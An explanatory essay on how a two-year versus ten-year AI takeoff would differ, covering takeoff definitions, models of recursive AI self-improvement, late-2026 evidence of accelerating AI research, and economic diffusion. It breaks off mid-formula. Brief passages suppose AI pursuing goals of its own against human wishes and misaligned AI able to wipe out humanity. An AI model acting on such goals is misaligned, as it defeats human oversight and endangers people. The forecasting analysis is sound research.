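# Two-Year and Ten-Year AI Takeoffs: How Much the Timescale Changes the Impact

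## What a two-year and a ten-year takeoff are

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human intellectual work to doing all of it. AI research is intellectual work, so AI that can do part of it speeds up the development of AI that can do more. This feedback distinguishes a takeoff from ordinary technical progress. The period ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, in which AI is far more capable than the best humans in essentially every field.

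Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. Two years and ten years are useful to compare because forecasters take both seriously and both are fast. Electricity raised productivity in American factories two to four decades after its first adoption, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked. Even a ten-year takeoff would be much faster than that.

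### Duration, date and jumps

The length of a takeoff is separate from its starting date, which people in the field call "timelines". A takeoff could begin next year and last ten years, or begin in 2045 and last two. In a working paper on the best time to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats the time before AGI and the time after it as separate choices. For many settings of his models, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

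When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions, but the answers may be related, and people disagree about how. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument, associated with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy suggests the opposite, because if AGI is easier to build than expected, it comes sooner and the takeoff is shorter.

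A short takeoff also doesn't need a sudden jump in what AI can do. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Mount Everest as an analogy. The mountain's face is continuous, with every point about as high as the points a millimetre away, but it is still too steep to ski. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the report's lessons, Davidson estimates that even if progress has no kinks, there is about a 15 percent chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year.

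### Four yardsticks

The older definition, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Two years and ten years both count as moderate. This definition is less useful for studying jobs or elections because it starts counting only when AI already matches people at everything, and much of the disruption could be over by then.

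Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in his February 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, according to the version quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows around 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a bit over twenty years, so even a "slow" takeoff would mean growth about six times as fast as today's.

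*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in this test. AI's output might grow explosively for years while remaining too small to show up in world output, then suddenly far exceed all other output. The test would classify this takeoff as fast even though the technology had progressed gradually.

Christiano answered with a simple calculation. It assumes that AI and human workers are perfect substitutes, so world output is the sum of what each produces, and that AI's output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the first one-year doubling happens when AI's output grows from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. Over the previous four years, AI's output had grown from almost nothing to one unit, which very nearly doubled the total, and ordinary human growth covers the rest. The takeoff therefore counts as "slow", but only just. If AI's output instead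 grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do. No four-year doubling has come before it, so the takeoff counts as "fast". In this simplified model, the result depends on whether AI's output multiplies by more or less than about three each year, which is different from how long the takeoff lasts.

Christiano thought the process would be slower than the sum implied for several reasons, including that people and AI are worth more together than apart. Still, the reply raised Christiano's own estimate of the chance of a "fast" result from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with most of the increase in cases near the boundary. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress very soon.

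Davidson defines takeoff by what AI could do, rather than by its effect on the economy so far. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of intellectual tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate 100 percent. AI could "readily" automate a task if it would be profitable for organisations to rearrange their work so that AI could do it, and if they could finish rearranging within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people now doing those tasks.

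Davidson admits that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. A threshold of 5 percent might catch a one-off success such as self-driving cars, while at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. Still, 20 percent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion of work a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote and about half of it paid for labour.

By this measure, Davidson estimated in 2023 that a takeoff had about a 50 percent chance of lasting less than three years and about an 80 percent chance of lasting less than ten. A two-year takeoff would therefore be faster than Davidson's median, and a ten-year takeoff would be towards the slow end of the range, though far from the extreme. Davidson called the odds "not robust", and they depend on which tasks are counted: the median in the same report rises from three years to five when only AI research and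 development tasks are included. It would also be hard to measure what percentage of tasks AI can do.

Ajeya Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) measures takeoff speed by how many years of technical progress would happen per calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. A year of progress is the average amount human scientists and engineers achieved per year in those fields over the past twenty years, so a century of progress in a decade would be a rate of ten. An advantage of this measure is that it tracks changes people outside AI companies would notice. But it starts roughly where Davidson's measure ends, so a ten-year takeoff in Davidson's sense could lead straight into a very fast one in Cotra's.

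Forecasters have since moved on to milestones within AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that the same group expects 1.5 years between an automated coder and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task, if AI companies go at full speed without regulation. This figure isn't directly comparable to Davidson's three years, because Davidson starts counting from a fifth of all intellectual work rather than from an automated coder. But it shows that something like the two-year case has become a mainstream forecast among people who model takeoffs for a living.

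*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, thinks Lifland and colleagues may be overreacting. He puts the chance of even a narrower milestone, AI taking over AI research, below 50 percent for 2027.

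### Why "slow" still means years

In this debate, a "slow takeoff" usually means one that takes years, and hardly ever the several decades a newcomer would naturally assume. A few years counts as slow because the term got its meaning by contrast with a scenario in which AI goes from human level to superhuman in days. In Cotra's version of the slow view, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable "within a matter of years".

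A second confusion arises because Christiano expected progress to be smooth, and "slow" came to mean "smooth". The forum writer Raemon objects to this in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. If progress is smooth, useful AI starts speeding up AI research early, whereas if progress is jumpy, nobody applies AI seriously to AI research until near the end. A smooth takeoff might well end at an earlier date as a result. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had time. For the same reason, giving a number of years is safer than calling a takeoff fast or slow.

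Cotra claims that takeoff speed underlies a huge range of disagreements about the risks of AI. One is whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. It probably would if a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons. Another is whether AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity. For Cotra, that depends on how quickly the AI could invent the means. A third is whether to slow AI down. A delay of a year or two is worth more when each year brings a century of new technology.

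Cotra offers this diagnosis without survey evidence. It seems right but incomplete, for two reasons. First, Sarma and colleagues find three separate disputes among forecasters: whether present methods lead to AGI at all, how fast AI's abilities rise, and how fast capable AI spreads through the economy. Cotra's measure counts changes in the physical world, so it combines the last two. (The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly treats rapid self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation as three separate claims, each involving a separate view about speed.) Second, the widest gap in Cotra's account is between people who expect a takeoff and people who expect none. Someone who thinks AI will add half a percentage point to economic growth will disagree about nearly everything with someone who expects molecular nanotechnology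 within months, but it doesn't follow that two-year and ten-year takeoffs are very different from each other.

### The two cases

Davidson's measure of takeoff suits this comparison best because it covers the period when AI is already useful but people still do much of the work. Both takeoffs start on the same date, with AI that could readily do 20 percent of intellectual tasks, and end when AI could do 100 percent, which takes two years in one case and ten in the other.

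If AI's share of all intellectual work rose in a straight line, it would grow by 40 percentage points a year in the two-year case and 8 in the ten-year case, though the real path would probably steepen over time. The technical pace differs even more. Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as AI at the 20 percent mark. To get there in two years, effective compute would have to grow 100-fold every year, compared with about 2.5-fold over ten years.

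This set-up is artificial in two ways. It ignores why the takeoff is short or long, although a takeoff that lasts ten years because AGI is difficult differs from one that lasts that long because governments hold it back. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants such a delay, with superintelligence held off until 2040. The set-up also ends at AGI, although AI would keep improving after that. Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence follows in less than a year unless people choose to go slower.

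### What AI can do and what it changes

Both cases describe a *capability takeoff*, the rise in what AI systems are able to do. The *impact takeoff*, the rise in what AI changes in the world, can happen on a different schedule. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of economic tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent to doing more than 95 percent. Impact would be slower because new technologies usually take a long time to spread, workers and organisations that stand to lose will try to block this one, and people will be cautious about letting machines make decisions even when the machines are good at it.

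Davidson was not confident in the ordering. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release far stronger ones all at once, and very capable AI might be good at overcoming obstacles to its own use, for instance by honestly persuading regulators. If AI pursues goals of its own against human wishes, impact could arrive much more suddenly than capability did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, as Sarma and colleagues note, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. A fivefold difference in how fast capability rises could therefore lead to a much smaller difference in how fast anything else changes.

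### Three kinds of outcome

An effect can be "sensitive to the timescale" in several ways, so it helps to sort outcomes by how they depend on time.

Some outcomes depend only on the endpoint. Both takeoffs end, by definition, with AI able to do the same list of tasks, so anything that follows from that list alone is also the same in both. This leaves aside path dependence, where the route itself has a lasting effect. Two years after the start, the two worlds will look very different because one takeoff has finished and the other is still under way, so the fair comparison is at the same level of capability, or once both takeoffs are over.

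Other outcomes accumulate over time. At a constant rate, their total over a ten-year takeoff is five times the total over a two-year one. Danger can accumulate this way too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff in which hazards build up over time, so that slowing down has a drawback as well as a benefit. For example, a constant 2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe comes to about 4 percent over two years and about 18 percent over ten. But the length of the takeoff doesn't by itself determine which case is worse, because the yearly risk may depend on the speed. If each year of the two-year takeoff were five times as dangerous, the total risks would be about equal. If each were ten times as dangerous, the ten-year takeoff would be much safer.

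The remaining outcomes depend on how the length of the takeoff compares with an adjustment time, the time that workers, firms or institutions need to adapt. For a tenant who needs three months to find a new flat, it matters little whether the landlord gives one year's notice or two, or one day's notice or two. The difference between one month's notice and five matters much more, because only five months is long enough to find a flat. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes this kind of problem when it warns that decisions will come on a timescale far shorter than human institutions are built for.

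In a simple model, the required change rises steadily over a takeoff of T years, and an institution with an adjustment time of a years closes its remaining gap at a rate of 1/a per year. When the takeoff ends, the institution still has to absorb a share of the change equal to (a/T) × (1 − e^(−T/a)).

| Adjustment time | Not yet absorbed after a two-year takeoff | Not yet absorbed after a ten-year takeoff |
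|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 25% | 5% |
| 5 years | 82% | 43% |
| 30 years | 97% | 85% |

The difference between the two takeoffs is 20 percentage points for the quick adapter, 39 for the one that needs five years, and 12 for the one that needs thirty. People and institutions that take a few years to adjust benefit most from the eight extra years. Those that adapt within months largely cope at either speed, and those that need a generation are far behind in both cases.

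## The feedback loop that sets the length of a takeoff

Better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI with the same computing power, and a more capable AI can do more of the research that finds better algorithms. The length of a takeoff depends largely on how much each round of improvement speeds up the next. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the takeoff might be over within a couple of years. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the feedback loop still helps, but further progress depends on adding chips and people.

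In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what separates these outcomes. They show that even fully automated research can slow down, so machines able to design better machines would not necessarily bring an intelligence explosion, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that they "unquestionably" would. They look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

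### Around the loop

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less computing power to train an AI to a given standard. By 2026, training a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing power than it had in 2019.

Existing algorithms affect the search for new ones both directly and through AI. The direct effect is mixed, because past discoveries supply tools for new ones but also use up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 percent larger stock of ideas has raised the rate of discovery by much less than 1 percent, and those industries have kept growing steadily only by employing more and more researchers. The effect through AI is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up discovery.

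Each of these effects is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. Elasticities along a chain multiply, and separate chains add up. The total elasticity of new algorithmic progress to existing algorithmic efficiency, E, is therefore:

E = (algorithms → discovery) + (algorithms → capability) × (capability → discovery)

Acceleration is self-sustaining when E is greater than 1. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to the current level. If algorithms become twice as efficient and discoveries also come twice as fast, the growth rate stays the same. It rises only if discoveries come more than twice as fast, and gradually falls if they come less than twice as fast.

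Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent better algorithms speed up discovery directly by 0.4 percent and also raise AI capability by 2 percent. If each 1 percent of capability speeds up discovery by another 0.4 percent, the AI adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and E is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. Without AI in the research team, E is only 0.4, and progress gradually slows unless the company keeps hiring.

### A thousandfold improvement at three strengths

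The following calculation is only an illustration. Let algorithmic efficiency, A, start at 1 and grow at first at a rate of ln 3 a year, which would triple it annually if the rate held. Human labour and computing power stay fixed, and so does E. The growth rate at any moment is then ln 3 × A^(E−1), and the time T that a 1,000-fold improvement takes, in years, is:

T = (1/ln 3) ∫ A^(−E) dA, with A running from 1 to 1,000

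When E is 1, this equals ln 1,000 / ln 3. Otherwise it equals (1,000^(1−E) − 1) / ((1−E) × ln 3).

| E | First tenfold gain | Second tenfold gain | Third tenfold gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 years | 3.0 years | 3.7 years | 9.1 years |
| 1 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 0.4 years | 0.1 years | 1.8 years |

(The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) A total of ten years corresponds to an E of about 0.87, and a total of two years to about 1.43. Near the threshold, raising E from just 0.9 to 1.1 cuts the total from 9.1 years to 4.5. Predicting whether a takeoff will last two years or ten would therefore require measuring E very precisely.

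The two cases would also be hard to tell apart early on. After six months, efficiency would be 1.9 times its starting level if E is 1.5, and 1.7 times if E is 0.9, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. Most of the difference comes later. If E is 0.9, each tenfold gain takes longer than the last, while if E is 1.5, the final tenfold gain takes about six weeks.

The example leaves out the chips and staff that real companies keep adding, which would shorten all three totals. E is also unlikely to stay constant. With E fixed at 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 1.82 years. That is physically impossible, so something has to weaken the loop before then.

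### How strong the loop is now

E is hard to measure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities whose product must exceed 1. One is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and research staff and experimental computing power have each grown at about the same rate. Another is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points.

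The remaining quantity is how much each extra point of capability adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on this, so they calculate how large the effect would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, and get about 15 percent per point. A point is roughly the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The 15 percent figure is based on past efficiency gains. Companies had to triple their research effort to triple efficiency again, and each tripling of efficiency adds seven points. For the loop to run unaided, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent, compounded.

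Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, seven points would not quite produce the doubling of research effort that the loop requires.

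This conclusion is fragile because the 9 percent comes from engineers' opinions of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only part of research, so total research effort rises by less than the engineers' output. Kwa (2026) estimated the gain from behaviour instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and under standard economic assumptions Kwa infers that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. If the gain were only twofold, the return would be about 4 percent per point.

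On the other hand, 9 percent is an average over a period in which the return was probably rising, so the latest value could be higher. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but one estimate in the same paper's survey is tenfold across all training techniques. With that figure and all else equal, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent average already exceeds. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding work grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing much faster than the calibration assumes.

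*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similarly close result with a different model. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research each unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

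Capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the return for each, where anything above 1 is enough. The estimate for capability, which Tadepalli infers from the growing length of tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22). The estimate for efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52).

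In simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs, the loop sustains itself 49 percent of the time. The share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress could also overturn Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. We would therefore learn more about the length of a takeoff from better measurements of algorithmic progress than from almost anything else.

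### Limits from computing power and data

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that companies use for experiments and for training, and either could be the main constraint. Researchers have to test their ideas, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If an AI can think of a hundred promising changes a day but the company only has enough chips to test five, thinking faster won't help much. It is an open question how far choosing experiments well can make up for running fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from companies' past spending, but their results were inconclusive.

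Training could also be a constraint. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many past algorithmic advances helped large training runs far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which capability equals computing power times the smaller of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If computing power is stuck at 10, capability can't exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

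AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. Suppose training needs two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI improves the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Growth spurts matter for forecasting because a loop can pass the threshold for a year and then drop back below it, so a ten-year takeoff could begin like a two-year one.

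The evidence is mixed on whether data would limit progress. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered training text and better material for the later stages of training. Filtering seems to give a one-time boost, although AI could help produce the later-stage material. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets AI get more out of the data it has, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

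Finally, the loop may improve some abilities much faster than others. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including coding, much of mathematics and tuning algorithms. Those abilities might be enough to keep AI research accelerating while AI remains mediocre at work that is hard to grade. The takeoff isn't over until AI can do that work too, so it could still take ten years, even if AI research advances rapidly for most of that time.

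### Software alone, or chips and factories as well

The loop described so far runs through software alone. In a longer loop through the physical economy, AI earns money that buys chips, which are used to train better AI. In a fuller version, AI also designs the chips, and robots build the factories and power stations.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, these economic loops add to the software loop, which makes acceleration easier to sustain. Their calibration puts the software loop's strength at about 0.6, where 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, so the economic loops would need to supply roughly another 0.4. The economic loops work more slowly, because building a chip factory takes much longer than writing a program.

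Part of this longer loop is already operating inside AI companies, where growing revenue pays for more computing power. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 the article covers. The effect on the wider economy is still small, partly because firms are slow to adopt AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

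Rough arithmetic shows why a two-year takeoff would have to rely on software. The world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. Davidson thought a takeoff would need a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, so algorithms would have to supply the remaining 900-fold or so, close to the thousandfold gain in the example above. Even a large breakthrough in chip-making would arrive too late to make much difference.

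Over ten years, hardware could contribute far more. Even if computing capacity only doubled each year, it would grow about 1,000-fold. Power supplies, capital, the size of the economy and public opposition could all limit that growth. Local resistance helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Growing 1,000-fold would probably require AI to help pay for and build the hardware.

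The two cases would therefore look different even at the same level of capability. In a two-year takeoff that runs on software, AGI arrives before factories and power grids have changed much. Physical change comes afterwards, perhaps very fast, because AI can by then do all the engineering. In a ten-year takeoff that runs on hardware, people would see new power stations, chip plants and robots while AI still couldn't do much of their intellectual work. Physical change thus comes at a lower level of AI capability in the slower takeoff, but five years after the start, the faster one may have produced more of it.

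A takeoff's duration only tends to match the type of loop. Software could also drive most of a ten-year takeoff if E stays a little below 1, or if AGI turns out to need far more than Davidson guessed.

### The evidence of late 2026

When Davidson estimated the odds of different takeoff lengths in 2023, there were hardly any measurements of the feedback loop. In a METR survey two years later, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8 percent.

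Expectations were still fairly restrained in early 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, had described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch that takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.

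The evidence changed on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

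This figure is uncertain. It drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to the maximum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying trend, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are added.

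Outsiders can't check the rest because, according to METR, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover the material on bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence on whether the loop can keep going. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But AI still can't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, as Bot Mutiny also reports. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools, and this limit leaves some room for that view.

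Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and if it matters as much as experiments, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

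Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that a 40-fold speed-up of labour would much more than double progress. Cotra's figure is closer to Redwood's view and matches informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now put their uplift at about 12. If the uplift rose from fourfold in the spring to twelvefold in the autumn, the loop has probably passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, unless the newer models are more than about seven index points ahead. But both numbers are self-reported, and staff may have meant different things by them.

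Progress may not keep accelerating after its rate doubles. According to Cotra, ideas keep getting harder to find, so the boost AI gives researchers has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate. Progress would slow again if that boost levelled off, but if it keeps growing faster than ideas get harder to find, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Forecasters still reacted strongly. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They place that milestone roughly where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher,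 had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Most of these forecasts give dates, but METR's estimate also implies a rough takeoff length. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and Davidson's 10,000-fold increase takes four years. Doubling the rate of progress shortens that to two years. The figure of 1.4 for all developers gives just under three years, and the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR would not find surprising gives between about three years and sixteen months. These results are at least as uncertain as Davidson's guess, and they hold only if benchmark scores track effective compute.

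If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, takeoff would last ten years, but algorithms alone have been improving faster than that. For a takeoff to last that long, either progress would have to slow well below its historical rate, because of bottlenecks or by choice, or the distance to AGI would have to be much greater than Davidson thought.

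## How much of the speed reaches economic output

A feedback loop fast enough to produce AGI in two years would not by itself make the economy grow quickly. Organisations have to use AI to produce more before it raises gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The timing and size of the increase depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, what else they have to change, how much new equipment they need, and which tasks AI still can't do.

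### From capability to output

A firm that wants to use AI has to find out what it does well, come to trust it with real work and satisfy regulators. Then it usually has to reorganise, because most jobs involve more than thinking. A talk summary published by Princeton University places most careers in a "messy middle", where jobs survive because they combine intellectual work with social and physical tasks. An AI that draws building plans in a minute won't produce more houses until planning offices, suppliers and builders can handle more work. The builders will also need more cranes, and the AI will need more data centres.

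Economists call the tasks that AI can't yet do "weak links", because they limit the output of the whole chain. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the economy substitutes tasks that have become cheaper for those that haven't. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 0.5, so a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a task raises its relative use by only about 5 percent.

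At that value, if AI performs half of all tasks in unlimited amounts for free and labour is the only other input, output doubles at first because people still do the same amount of the remaining tasks. It reaches four times its original level once the displaced workers have moved into those tasks. In general, if AI takes over a share f of tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f) before workers move and 1/(1 − f)² afterwards. At 90 percent the factors are 10 and 100, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

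As AI makes some goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on whatever AI doesn't make. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth can therefore stay steady even when automation is nearly complete. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calibrate a model of weak links to American history and run two simulations of the future, one in which AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole and one in which it resembles the computer sector, where automation has been much faster. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's results that output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. If those results are right, a two-year takeoff and a ten-year one would have almost the same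 effect on output.

### The diffusion lag

The diffusion lag is the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it for that task. In a simple model, the number of tasks AI can do rises linearly over a takeoff of T years, firms start using AI for each task an average of L years after it becomes able to do it, and each task then adds the same amount to output. AI can do half of the new tasks by year T/2, so half of the output gain has arrived by year T/2 + L.

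With an eight-year lag, the two-year takeoff reaches that midpoint in year 9 and the ten-year takeoff in year 13. The ratio is about 1.4, although the ten-year takeoff lasts five times as long. With a one-year lag, the midpoints come in years 2 and 6, a ratio of 3. The gap is four years in both examples, but it is a smaller share of the total time when the lag is longer.

Firms don't all take the average time. If their lags range evenly from zero to twice the average, the midpoints stay the same, but output can't rise as abruptly.

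| Average lag | Midpoint, two-year takeoff | Midpoint, ten-year takeoff | Share of the gain in the fastest year, two-year takeoff | Share of the gain in the fastest year, ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 1 | Year 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 year | Year 2 | Year 6 | 44% | 10% |
| 3 years | Year 4 | Year 8 | 17% | 10% |
| 8 years | Year 9 | Year 13 | 6% | 6% |

Once the average lag reaches about five years, the fastest year is no faster in the two-year takeoff than in the ten-year one. The slowest adopters then set the pace in both. If the whole gain tripled output, for example, an eight-year lag would mean that AI added at most about 7 percent a year in either case. With a one-year lag, the best year would add about 62 percent in the two-year takeoff and 12 percent in the ten-year one. (If the last tasks add the most, as weak links imply, the midpoints come later in both.)

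So a great deal depends on how long the lag really is. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A lag of 69 years would put the midpoints in years 70 and 74, and nobody would care how long the takeoff had lasted. But I wouldn't read these dates as

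 a measurement of the lag. They are answers to separate questions, and changing the wording of a single question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues' paper, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026, puts most of these obstacles into one model of the American economy. The model splits work into tasks and each task into many instances, such as reviewing one contract. AI takes on some instances while people keep doing the rest. Only "cognitive" occupations are exposed to AI. These are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers.

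A scenario consists mainly of five assumptions: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks in which firms use it, the productivity gain each time, how often AI replaces a worker rather than assisting one, and how many new tasks for people appear for each one automated. The first three largely determine the gain in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital:

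productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per instance

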